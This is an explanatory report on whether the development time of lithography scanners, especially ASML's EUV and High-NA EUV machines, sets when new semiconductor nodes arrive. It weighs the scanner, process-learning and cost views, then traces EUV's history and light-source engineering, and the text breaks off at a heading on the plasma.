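# Whether the development time of lithography tools sets when new semiconductor nodes arrive

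## What nodes, lithography scanners and pacing constraints are

Semiconductor lithography is the step in chipmaking that transfers a circuit pattern onto a wafer, the thin disc of silicon that a factory later cuts into chips. Chipmakers do this with a scanner, a machine that projects the pattern onto the wafer with light. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. ASML says that EUV took more than two decades to develop, and that it spent more than €6 billion on the research over 17 years.

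Chipmakers introduce their manufacturing processes in generations called nodes, such as 7 nm, N2 (from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker) and 18A (from Intel). A new node usually fits more transistors into the same area, which requires printing finer patterns. The machines that print them, called scanners, take a very long time to develop, and may therefore set the date of the node. But a node also needs a working process, masks and resists good enough to work with the scanner, and a price that customers will pay, and any of these could be ready last.

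### How a scanner prints one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and, in advanced chips, more than a dozen layers of metal wiring above them. The factory makes these layers one at a time. It first coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film. The scanner then shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. The scanner's optics shrink the image, typically fourfold, and focus it on the resist. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the machine as essentially a projection system that prints one copy of the pattern, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next.

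Light changes the resist chemically, so a developing liquid can wash away some parts and leave others. The remaining resist shields the material beneath it while the factory etches the gaps or fills them with another material. Workers then strip the resist and begin the next layer, which has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometres. The scanner does only part of this work, and its precision is lost if the resist blurs a line that the optics imaged sharply or the etch eats through the resist.

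Chipmakers use two kinds of scanner, deep ultraviolet (DUV) and EUV. DUV machines focus their light with lenses. The most capable ones, immersion scanners, use 193 nm light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV machines use mirrors in a vacuum because most materials, including lenses, absorb EUV light (ASML, *Lenses and mirrors*). The German company Zeiss supplies the optics for both. Chipmakers reserve EUV for the most intricate layers of a chip and print the rest with DUV, partly because of the price. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) puts an immersion scanner at about €50 million and a state-of-the-art EUV scanner at more than €300 million.

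### What a node is

The number in a node's name once referred to two dimensions on the chip, according to the journalist Samuel K. Moore in *The Node Is Nonsense*. These were the gate length, which is the distance that current crosses inside a transistor, and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Through the 1970s and 1980s the two were roughly equal, and engineers shrank both by about 30 percent with each generation. This doubled the number of transistors per square millimetre, because a rectangle with sides 0.7 times as long has 0.49 times the area.

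Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the mid-1990s. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Intel's 22 nm node, introduced in 2011, had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch, and nothing important on the chip measured 22 nm. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who led the industry's technology roadmap, told Moore that the node number had by then "absolutely no meaning". Node names are not comparable across companies either. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, published by All About Industries, reports that the density of Intel's "10 nm" process is closer to what TSMC and Samsung call "7 nm".

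Intel's 18A shows that a node can now advance substantially without finer printing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists the spacing between transistor gates as 50 nm on both 18A and the earlier node, Intel 3. The spacing of the lowest metal wires grew from 30 nm to 32 nm. Yet Intel (2026) reports 1.3 times the chip density of Intel 3 and 18 percent more performance for the same power. Much of the improvement comes from a new transistor, whose gate wraps fully around the channel, and from moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* explains that the lowest layers on the front no longer need extremely tight spacing because the power lines have moved. Intel reports up to 44 percent fewer masks and up to 42 percent fewer process steps at two of those layers.

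A node is any set of improvements that a chipmaker decides to sell under a new name, and it arrives when the company starts selling chips made that way in volume. If a scanner is late, the chipmaker can postpone the node, or it can ship on schedule under the same name with a coarser pattern than it had hoped for. A list of launch dates will show the delay only if the chipmaker postpones the node.

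### The resolution formula

The smallest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch, as defined above, is here that of a dense row of parallel lines. If each line starts 80 nm after the last, the half-pitch is 40 nm. The wavelength is that of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect and focus on the wafer. It equals the sine of half the cone's angle multiplied by the refractive index of the material between the last lens and the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1. Water bends light more strongly than air, and with water in the gap ASML's optics reach 1.35.

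The remaining symbol, k1, covers everything else about the process, including the angle at which light strikes the mask, the quality of the resist and the design of the mask. ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25. Engineers push towards that limit with techniques such as optical proximity correction, which deliberately distorts the pattern on the mask so that the printed image comes out right. According to ASML's *Pushing k1 further*, this correction is often used together with tailored illumination.

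With typical values of k1, the formula gives the following:

| Method | Wavelength | NA | k1 | Half-pitch | Half-pitch at the limit, k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm | 35.7 nm |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm | 10.2 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.32 | 8 nm | 6.1 nm |

The EUV results match the resolutions that ASML advertises for its two lines of EUV machine, 13 nm and 8 nm. For immersion, *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) gives 36.5 nm, slightly finer than 40 nm. That implies a k1 of about 0.255, almost at the limit. A factory needs more margin than that to print billions of features without a fault, so 40 nm is the more useful figure.

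The move from immersion to EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14 but the half-pitch only by a factor of three, because EUV's mirrors have a much lower numerical aperture than the lenses and water used in immersion. High-NA EUV recovers some of that aperture, but it needs new optics and has a shallower depth of focus.

The three terms on the right-hand side also differ in how much work they take to change. A chipmaker can lower k1 on a machine it already owns. A higher NA requires a new lens or a new set of mirrors. A new wavelength requires a new light source, optics, resists and processes all at once, and the industry has rarely attempted it. Es'kin and colleagues list five wavelengths over six decades (436, 365, 248, 193 and 13.5 nm).

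Chipmakers can also get below the single-exposure limit by building one fine layer in several passes, which is called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the factory prints every second line with one mask, then prints the lines in between with another. Two immersion exposures at a half-pitch of 40 nm can produce a layer at 20 nm this way. Another version needs only one exposure for the lines. The factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and removes the line itself, leaving two narrow walls in its place. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. Each pass adds steps, time and chances for error, and the passes have to align very precisely. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* advertises an immersion scanner for this purpose that exposes 295 wafers an hour with the alignment that multiple patterning demands.

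The formula limits what one exposure can do, but a node can stay within that limit or get past it without the newest scanner. Its finest layer may need only one exposure on an older scanner. For example, the wires of 18A have a pitch of 32 nm, and Low-NA EUV can comfortably print their half-pitch of 16 nm. A node may also print finer features than one exposure allows by using a more expensive process.

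### What would count as a pacing constraint

A factor is the pacing constraint on a node if the node's first chips would have gone on sale earlier had that factor been ready a year sooner, with everyone else's work starting from the same position.

A tool or material delays a node only if it is not ready when the chipmaker needs it, however long it took to develop. EUV took more than twenty years, but even a scanner with that long a development time causes no delay if it is ready early enough. A resist developed in three years can delay a node if it is six months late.

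Suppose that a node needs a scanner, a resist and a process with acceptable yield (the share of chips that work), and that the three are developed independently. The scanner is ready in month 24, the resist in month 30 and the process in month 36, so the node arrives in month 36. Finishing the scanner twelve months earlier would not change that date. If the process were finished twelve months earlier, the node would arrive only six months earlier, because the resist would not be ready until month 30. When every factor is necessary and none depends on another, the node arrives when the last factor is ready, and speeding up the slowest factor helps only until it is ready as early as the next slowest.

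Neither assumption holds for real nodes. Some factors have substitutes. If multi-patterning with immersion scanners can produce the same layer as an EUV scanner, the node has to wait only for whichever method is ready first, and a late EUV scanner may make the chips more expensive without delaying them.

The test is easy to get wrong when factors depend on one another, because the work that finishes last is not always what set the date. For example, process learning, the chipmaker's work of making a new process function and raising its yield, happens partly on the scanner. If a chipmaker needs eighteen months of experiments on a new machine, delivering that machine a year earlier might bring the node forward by a full year, even though yield was the last thing to reach an acceptable level.

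Management research has a similar idea. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) studied ten changes of lithography technology between 1972 and 2009. They separate a technology's performance as developed, which depends on its components and design, from its performance as used, which also depends on the complements that customers combine with it. Their example is an electric car that performs well but has nowhere to charge. A scanner's complements include the mask and the resist. They argue that any of these elements can become a "binding constraint" on the whole. They set out to explain how fast a new kind of scanner displaces an old one in the market, which is different from the date of a node because a node can arrive on old scanners.

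### Four dates that are easy to confuse

A statement that a scanner "was ready" in some year can refer to several events, sometimes years apart.

A prototype produces its first images when it prints lines at the intended resolution. A single slow exposure on a test wafer is enough to prove that the optics and the light source work together.

The customer who buys the first machine mostly wants to learn on it. Adner and Kapoor measure the time from this first commercial sale until the new technology reaches a dominant share of the market.

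Tool readiness is the point at which the scanner meets the throughput, uptime and accuracy that volume production needs. Es'kin and colleagues say Low-NA EUV became commercially viable in 2018, after reliable light sources delivering more than 125 watts arrived.

A node arrives when its first chips are sold. That date may be well after tool readiness if the chipmaker still has to improve yield, or before it if the node does not use the new scanner.

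High-NA EUV shows that a lithography tool can be sold long before it is ready for production. ASML's first High-NA model was the EXE:5000, and the company designed a later one, the EXE:5200B, for volume production. In October 2025 ASML reported that customers had run more than 300,000 wafers on High-NA machines, and that some of them found the technology considerably more mature than Low-NA had been. A single immersion scanner running at its rated 295 wafers an hour would process 300,000 in about six weeks. So low a total fits a technology that chipmakers are still learning to use, between the first sale and the first chips.

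The date from which a scanner is counted as available can determine who is held responsible for a delay. Counting from the first sale attributes every later month to the chipmaker, including months when the machine broke down too often for use in a factory. Those months are attributed to the scanner's makers if the count starts at tool readiness.

### When a node arrives and how much of it there is

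A node can arrive on time and still be in short supply. In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for Low-NA EUV scanners at around 65 for the year. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027, to reach about 85, and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. By October, the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30 percent, and Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that the company had begun building a second major campus in Eindhoven in September.

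The shortage concerns the number of machines, so it does not prove that scanners hold back new nodes. Low-NA EUV scanners already work, and ASML's current model supports volume production at 2 nm. For illustration, suppose a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, and a node uses EUV for 20 layers. That machine can do the EUV work for about 190 wafers a day, or nearly 6,000 a month. Ten such machines would support close to 60,000 wafers a month, more than enough to put a new node on sale. If ASML could not deliver twenty machines, the industry would lose about 115,000 wafers a month, a serious loss of output that need not delay any node's launch.

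The separation is not perfect. A chipmaker whose first customer needs tens of millions of phone processors for a single launch cannot start with a small output, and a company that gets no scanners at all may have no node to sell. In such cases, the counterfactual test must also cover whether more machines would have brought the first sale forward. The shortfall that ASML expects in 2027 and 2028 is more likely to reduce volume than to delay new nodes. ASML attributes the demand to investment in AI and to customers speeding up their plans to expand capacity, and a chipmaker short of scanners for an expansion can still use the machines it has for its newest node first.

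## Three views of what sets the date of a node

Scanner makers tend to credit lithography with the pace of the chip industry. Process engineers talk more about yield and new transistors, and the executives who buy the machines talk about cost. Each of these explanations could be developed into an argument about when a node arrives, but hardly anyone has made the whole argument in public. Most of the statements concern one machine or Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so this section partly reconstructs all three views.

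### The scanner sets the date

In this view, customers want denser chips, and a chipmaker cannot shrink features below what it can print at a tolerable cost. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president and chief technology officer, argued along these lines around 2014 in *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law*, published by SPIE, the international optics society, attributing Moore's law up to that point to "shrink". Gordon Moore, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), credited rising density "to a considerable extent" to progress in lithography. Benschop, also of ASML, uses almost the same qualifier, "to a large extent", in *How Lithography Enables Moore's Law*.

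The next premise is that only a new scanner moves the printing limit. Goossens, in *The amazing longevity of Moore's Law*, another ASML account, says that advances in wavelength, numerical aperture or k1 "somehow enabled" each new generation of technology. But a chipmaker can lower k1 without buying a new scanner. By Goossens's figures, k1 has fallen from around 1.00 to below 0.30 on the most critical DUV layers, which on its own makes features more than three times finer. That history is good evidence that lithography matters, but weaker evidence that new scanners do. The premise is stronger today, because going from 0.30 to the physical floor of 0.25 would shrink features by only another 17 percent. Multi-patterning can get past that floor, but it requires extra processing steps.

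The last premise is that scanners take longer to develop than processes. Chipmakers bring out a new node every two or three years, but EUV scanners, for example, took two decades to develop. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) counts those decades from 1997, when American chipmakers and national laboratories formed a consortium.

A scanner that takes a long time to develop can still be ready on time if work starts early enough. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EUV research began in the 1980s, when the industry already expected to need new light sources. The argument therefore also depends on nobody being able to forecast such a long project well enough to finish it when a particular node needs it. EUV is good evidence for that. Van den Brink's article put EUV's entry into production at the 10 nm node, with volume production typically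 needing 1,500 wafers a day in 2016, but EUV was not commercially viable until 2018, about two years late.

Predictions of what chipmakers would need have also been wrong. The 2020 tribute *Martin van den Brink*, which honored him as an industry "All Star", said nodes beyond 3 nm would need High-NA EUV. TSMC has since planned nodes through 2029 without it.

### Process learning sets the date

The opposing case begins with the nodes that chipmakers have made on old scanners. KitGuru reported that Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told a conference, "We know we can get through 10nm without EUV". Mark Bohr, a senior Intel process engineer who was then researching the 7 nm process, went further in eeNews Europe's *EUV not needed at 10 or 7nm, says Intel*, saying, "I believe there is a way without EUV". Intel was already using triple patterning on at least one critical layer at 14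 nm.

On this view, process learning accounts for the years between nodes when existing scanners can make the next one. The analyst Handel Jones told eeNews Europe that Intel had needed 18 months to fix its parametric yield (the share of chips that meet their speed and power targets) at 14 nm. Intel made that node with immersion scanners, a mature technology, so a late scanner cannot easily explain those 18 months.

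New transistor designs add to the work of introducing a node. SPIE's *Lithography still matters, but challenges change* reports two conference talks. Luc Van den hove, then head of the Belgian research centre imec, said that finer lithography was no longer enough and that the industry would also need new transistor designs and chips built in three dimensions. Learning to manufacture the new transistors would be difficult. Philip Wong, TSMC's chief scientist, cautioned that "Technology introduction is always longer than you think". He said the field still needed innovation in lithography, but wanted it to improve throughput and alignment as well as resolution.

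Intel seems to have limited how much its engineers had to learn at once. Real World Tech's *Intel 4 Process Scales Logic with Design, Materials, and EUV* describes how the company restricted the complexity of its Intel 4 node, which emphasised performance over maximum density. This let the development team concentrate on a few risky changes, including new materials and Intel's adoption of EUV. If a team can handle only a limited number of changes at once, and a new scanner and a new transistor need the same engineers, getting the scanner earlier may not make the node arrive much sooner.

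None of these people claimed that process learning always sets the date of a node; that claim is a reconstruction from their separate remarks. Intel's 10 nm node fits it best but is also the most disputed case. Intel planned to start mass production in the second half of 2016. In December 2018, it was still making only a handful of processors on the node, according to Shilov (2018) in *Intel: EUV-Enabled 7nm Process Tech is on Track*. The delay looks like slow process learning, but Intel was trying to learn a process that had to do without EUV, and Bohr himself had said that EUV could replace three or four masks with one in some cases. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, blames the years of delay on Intel's caution about EUV. Someone who thinks the scanner sets the date can therefore also count 10 nm as evidence, on the grounds that good yields came late because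 the scanner did.

### Cost and supporting technologies set the date

A third group accepts that the scanner works but asks whether anyone should use it yet. Nenni (2026), in *ASML High-NA EUV is Not Ready for High-Volume Production*, comes closest to stating this view in full. He accepts that High-NA EUV is technically feasible but says it still lacks suitable resists, masks and pellicles (the thin membranes that keep dirt off a mask), proven uptime, and an acceptable price. He calls adoption "a value proposition decision" and says that the customers of contract chipmakers now have a say in it.

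TSMC's executives talk in similar terms. The company told Zuhair that it weighs the "maturity, cost, and benefit to customers" of new tools and transistors before using them in volume production (*TSMC Is Reportedly Skipping High-NA EUV For The A14 (1.4nm) Process*). Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told Reuters in 2024, "I like the technology but I don't like the sticker price". In June 2026 the chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that TSMC had bought High-NA scanners for research and that only cost was keeping them out of mass production, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026). TSMC reasoned the same way about the previous generation of scanners. DV Hardware relayed a report that N7+, an early EUV node, used EUV for just four layers. TSMC confirmed only that it still double-patterned many layers with immersion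 scanners because of EUV's cost and maturity.

Cost and supporting technologies belong in one view because a weakness in the supporting technologies usually raises cost. Nenni explains that a higher numerical aperture leaves less depth of focus, so the resist has to be thinner. Thin resist absorbs fewer photons, and chance variations in where they land then produce broken lines and missing holes. More light would help, but the scanner would have to spend longer on each part of the wafer, which Cutress notes raises the cost per wafer. A more powerful source could restore the speed, but it would also heat the pellicle, which can warp.

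The price comparison depends on how many exposures the new scanner replaces. Cutress cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which drew on work at IBM, that one High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as a Low-NA exposure. At that ratio, High-NA costs more when it replaces two exposures and less when it replaces three. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, disputes that price is the obstacle. He argues that a High-NA scanner costs roughly twice as much as a Low-NA one, but double patterning needs two Low-NA scanners to do the same job, so the cost is about equal. He also notes that makers of DRAM, the most cost-sensitive chips, are adopting High-NA.

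Hutcheson thinks TSMC is really waiting for larger masks. High-NA optics expose only half the usual area at once, 429 square millimetres instead of 858, so a factory has to print a very large chip in two halves and stitch them together, which designers of AI chips dislike. Hutcheson expected larger masks in 2029, but ASML (2026) and TSMC now aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. TSMC intends to start volume production with High-NA in 2030, before the larger masks arrive, so waiting for them cannot be the whole explanation either.

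Nenni, Wei and Zhang explain when a chipmaker will adopt a scanner, but not when a node will arrive. TSMC can leave High-NA in the laboratory and still keep its nodes on schedule. Cost would set the date of a node only if customers refused the node until it became cheap enough. Bohr supplied part of that step when he said that the main purpose of smaller features was to lower the cost per transistor. A node that raised that cost would appeal only to customers who would pay for speed or lower power, so a chipmaker might well hold it back. The full argument is again a reconstruction.

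### What the views predict

The three views give different answers about what happens when one piece of the work finishes sooner or later than planned.

| What sets the date | If the scanner is late | If the scanner is early | If process learning speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner | The node slips, or ships with less shrink than planned | The node comes forward | Little changes, except for learning that needs the new scanner |
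| Process learning | The node ships on old scanners, with more steps | The date stays the same and the scanner goes to research | The node comes forward |
| Cost and supporting technologies | The node ships on time if multi-patterning is affordable, and otherwise waits | The scanner stays out of production until masks, resists and price are right | The node comes forward only if better yield makes it worth selling |

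If a scanner is late but the node still launches on time, that counts against the scanner view only if the node has roughly the density its maker had planned. The chipmaker may have kept to the date by accepting less shrink, which the launch date would not show.

When the scanner is early, the learning and cost views both predict that it will spend some time out of production. Learning is the likelier reason for the wait if the scanner yields worse than the old ones and engineers are still tuning the process, while cost is likelier if it yields just as well and the chipmaker still leaves it out. High-NA has started to provide this evidence. In July 2026, two months after Nenni called it unready, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using it on some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors and shipping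 them at yields that matched Low-NA. Low-NA can also print these layers, so the matching yields are weak evidence of how High-NA would perform on the finer patterns for which chipmakers would need it.

Faster learning makes the views hard to tell apart, because it raises yield, and yield affects cost. The cost of a good chip is the wafer's cost divided by the number of good chips on it. If yield rises from 60 to 75 percent and the wafer costs the same, each good chip becomes 20 percent cheaper. A node that had been delayed because its chips were too expensive could then arrive sooner, and both views would have predicted it.

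### The questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how far a chipmaker can stretch an old scanner. Lithographers have a poor record of predicting this. Gordon Moore told Scientific American that the industry had pushed optics further than he would have imagined, and SPIE's *FAB Expectations* repeats a joke among lithographers that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away. But stretching a scanner further gets more expensive. TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026) cites the view that multi-patterning with Low-NA EUV becomes increasingly constrained as nodes approach 1 nm. If stretching fails, or costs more than customers will pay, the scanner view could be right about later nodes even if it is wrong about recent ones.

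How soon chipmakers use a new scanner also matters. If they put it into production almost as soon as it reaches tool readiness, they were probably waiting for it. A gap of several years suggests that they had another way to make the node, or that something else was missing. Adner and Kapoor's study of earlier lithography transitions is relevant to the length of that gap. TSMC says it will adopt High-NA when it brings "meaningful, measurable benefit", as Zhang put it in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology*. TSMC therefore probably doesn't expect the scanner to set the date of its next node.

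The scanner view also depends on scanner development being hard to speed up. If more money or better methods could cut it from decades to a few years, makers could time a scanner to a node, and it would be late much less often. Spending alone did not shorten EUV's development that much. Works in Progress reports that ASML was spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development by 2015, over double its 2010 total, and EUV still needed another three years. These figures don't show how much later EUV would have been on a smaller budget.

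Finally, process learning may run alongside the wait for a scanner, or it may have to follow it. Suppose that a node needs the new scanner, and that a chipmaker receives one good enough for process work in month S. Let A be the months of learning that it can do without that scanner, such as work on the transistor, and B the months that it can do only afterwards. If both start from month zero, the node arrives in month

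T = max(S, A) + B

With S = 48, A = 30 and B = 18, the node arrives in month 66. Halving A changes nothing, because the chipmaker is still waiting for the scanner. Halving B brings the node forward by nine months, and delivering the scanner a year earlier brings it forward by twelve. If the chipmaker could also make the node on old scanners by month 60, the earlier scanner would bring the node forward by only six months, from month 60 to month 54.

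A chipmaker can also do some of B on an earlier product. According to Cutress, Intel designed 18A for Low-NA EUV and the node "would be fine without" High-NA, but Intel added it so that its engineers would learn the machine before 14A, where they will need it more. ASML says that Panther Lake production is also providing data to improve the scanner's setup and uptime. Because uptime is part of tool readiness, a chipmaker that waits for a finished scanner before it starts learning may also be delaying the scanner.

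## How EUV was developed and why its light source took so long

ASML began working on EUV in 1997, and the first phone containing an EUV-made chip went on sale in 2019. For much of the second half of that period, the light source was the main thing delaying the scanner. Engineers had made EUV light with lasers since the early 1990s but could not make enough to run a factory.

### From the first images to volume production

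Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, using a type of multilayer mirror that Russian scientists had studied in the 1970s. When he presented his results in 1986, the audience was "highly skeptical", he recalls in ASML's history of the technology, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). That same year, Bell Labs proposed a related idea to the US government, whose reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

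American government laboratories took up the idea anyway. Lawrence Livermore proposed a complete system in 1988, and a few years later Sandia and Bell Labs demonstrated one that got its light from a laser-heated plasma, as today's scanners do. The Department of Energy stopped funding the work in the mid-1990s. Intel paid to keep the researchers together and in 1997 led the formation of EUV LLC, a consortium of chipmakers. Before it closed in 2004, EUV LLC delivered a prototype, but not the factory-ready machine it had wanted by that year.

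In 1998 ASML formed a European consortium, EUCLIDES, with Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, a supplier of synchrotron light sources. It began working with the Americans in 1999. In 2001 ASML assigned a small team to build a prototype scanner, which took until 2006. ASML shipped one prototype to imec and another to a research college in Albany, New York, where researchers made the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008.

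Samsung received the first pre-production scanner, the NXE:3100, in 2010. ASML shipped its first production model, the NXE:3300, in 2013, but chipmakers needed another five years to reach volume production. *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Samsung and TSMC found the machines productive enough in 2018. Samsung's Galaxy Note10 phones followed in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, admits he once predicted volume production for 2006.

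Optics were the biggest worry at first, until Zeiss showed that it could make the mirrors. In 2005 the light source was still one of several unsolved problems, along with defect-free masks, resists and the lifetime of the optics. By late 2012, according to VerWey, the source was the last major technical hurdle. ASML (2012) reported in its third-quarter results that the new scanner's imaging met customers' requirements but that the light source was limiting its productivity. Van Gerven calls the stalled development of the source "by far the main reason" that EUV entered production almost a decade after the intended date of around 2010.

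Even if a powerful source had been ready in 2010, EUV chips might not have gone on sale that year. Benschop told Hofman that chipmakers needed one or two nodes to mature the technology after its launch, because they also had to improve masks, resists and chip-design software.

### Who paid for it

Governments and chipmakers provided the early funding. DARPA, the American defence research agency, estimated that it spent $1 billion on its advanced lithography programme between 1991 and 2005, though VerWey does not say how much of that went to EUV. In 1992 Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research, and in 1997 Intel and its partners committed $250 million to the national laboratories.

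ASML itself spent far more, over €6 billion. By 2012 it was short of cash and asked the customers already evaluating its first EUV scanners to help. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to its research over five years. Samsung promised €276 million, according to ASML (2012), and TSMC promised the same amount, which leaves €828 million for Intel.

The three also bought 23 percent of ASML for €3.85 billion, but ASML planned to return all of that money to its other shareholders, so none of it paid for research. Totals such as VerWey's $4 billion for Intel combine the share purchase with the research funding. The €1.38 billion in research funding also covered equipment for larger, 450 mm wafers, so not all of it was for EUV (ASML 2012).

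These payments are some evidence that chipmakers expected to benefit from getting EUV sooner. ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, said in *Intel and ASML Reach Agreements* (2012) that Intel's investments would benefit every chipmaker, so the three chipmakers were paying to speed up a machine their rivals could also buy.

In October 2012 ASML agreed to buy Cymer, the San Diego company developing the EUV light source, for $2.5 billion, and it completed the purchase in 2013. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* says the purchase was meant to speed up development of the source. Cymer's engineers had already spent 2011 and 2012 testing a redesigned laser that tripled the power, so the recovery began before the purchase, although the purchase may have sped it up.

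### Why the source needed more than 200 watts

A resist needs a certain amount of light energy per square centimetre, called the dose. A weak source can deliver the same dose as a strong one, but it takes longer, so the scanner prints fewer wafers an hour.

A wafer 300 mm across has an area of 707 cm². If the resist needs 17 millijoules per cm², the whole wafer needs 12 joules. At 100 wafers an hour, the scanner has 36 seconds for each wafer, but it spends about 60 percent of that time, or 21.6 seconds, on exposure and the rest on movement. Delivering 12 joules in 21.6 seconds takes about 0.55 watts at the wafer.

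Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, use the same 0.55 watts at the wafer and calculate that the source must supply more than 200 watts. Immersion scanners managed 200 wafers an hour with 90 watts. EUV source power is measured where the light enters the scanner, and the light then bounces off about ten mirrors on its way to the wafer. Even if each mirror reflects 67 percent, the peak value, only about 2 percent of the light gets through, so the source would need to supply 30 watts. If the mirrors averaged 60 percent, only 0.6 percent would get through and the source would need about 90 watts. Other losses must account for the rest, though the paper does not list them.

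If 200 watts gives 100 wafers an hour and the time spent on other movements stays the same, a 10-watt source gives about 8 wafers an hour and an 80-watt source about 53. A 250-watt source gives about 114, close to the 125 that ASML reports. Van den Brink's threshold for volume production, 1,500 wafers a day, would take 100 watts if the scanner never stopped and 150 watts if it ran three-quarters of the time. Greater source reliability can therefore partly make up for lower power.

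The slow development of the light source delayed the production scanner, and its low power also limited how much chipmakers could learn before that scanner arrived. Fomenkov and colleagues say that the 10-watt machines let chipmakers start developing processes five to seven years before production scanners were available, but at 8 wafers an hour each experiment took a long time. In a November 2019 talk, *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, Fomenkov reported that EUV scanners had exposed 2.5 million wafers since January 2018, more than in the previous seven years combined. Much of the increase came from having more machines, but each one could also process far more wafers.

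### How the source works and what went wrong

The source that made volume production possible fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, hitting each one twice. The first pulse reshapes the droplet and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a large curved mirror collects and sends into the scanner. This all happens in a chamber of low-pressure hydrogen.

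#### The tin droplets

Developers first tried firing lasers at rotating cylinders, tapes, sprays and thin jets of liquid. These put too much material in the laser's path, and much of it flew off as debris without producing useful light. Small droplets produce less debris because they contain less material.

The source makes its tin droplets by melting tin and using gas pressure to push it through a vibrating nozzle. The jet breaks into fine drops, and around a hundred of these merge in flight to form each final droplet, about 27 micrometres wide. The droplets travel at around 80 metres a second, 1.5 mm apart. At higher power, each exploding droplet began to deform the next, so engineers raised the gas pressure to make the droplets fly faster and further apart.

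The droplet generators also wore out or ran out of tin. Engineers improved the materials and kept contamination out of the tin, and by 2017 the average generator ran for about 780 hours (Fomenkov, 2017, *EUV Source for High Volume Manufacturing*). A 2019 design added a continuous supply of tin, so the source no longer had to stop for a refill.

#### The pre-pulse

The main laser beam is about 400 micrometres wide where it meets the tin. An untouched droplet would cover less than 0.5 percent of the beam's area, so most of the laser's energy would miss it. A weaker pulse, called the pre-pulse, arrives just before the main one and spreads the droplet to the width of the beam.

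Without a pre-pulse, the source turned about 1 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Adding one raised this to about 2.5 percent by 2013. Engineers at first flattened the tin droplet into a disc, but later found that a looser cloud of tin absorbed the laser better. Tests with clouds reached 6 percent. A cloud also gives off slower ions, which do less damage to the collector mirror.

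#### The carbon dioxide laser

ASML's suppliers settled on tin and a carbon dioxide laser in 2006. Peter Moulton of MIT Lincoln Laboratory says in EUV Litho's *2024 Source Workshop Abstracts* (2024) that the carbon dioxide laser was the best one for the job at the time.

The first version used the droplet as part of the laser. A laser builds up its beam by bouncing light between mirrors, and Cymer left one mirror out. When a droplet flew into position, it acted as the missing mirror and reflected light back, so the laser fired exactly when the droplet was in place. This simple design needed no separate timing system, but stray reflections drained the laser's energy early, and engineers could not control the shape of the pulse. The design reached only about 10 watts of EUV at customers' sites.

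The replacement laser starts with a small, precisely timed pulse and passes it through a chain of amplifiers. The new design produced 30 watts in the laboratory, and the pre-pulse raised this to 50. The stronger beam then overheated the lenses that focused it, so engineers replaced them with mirrors. They also added a fourth amplifier. Light reflected from the tin back into the laser and made it unstable. Blocking these reflections more than doubled the laser's usable amplification.

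Trumpf, the German company that supplies the lasers, says its EUV technology took more than 40 years of research, including more than 20 years of work with ASML (Kuo, 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*).

#### The plasma

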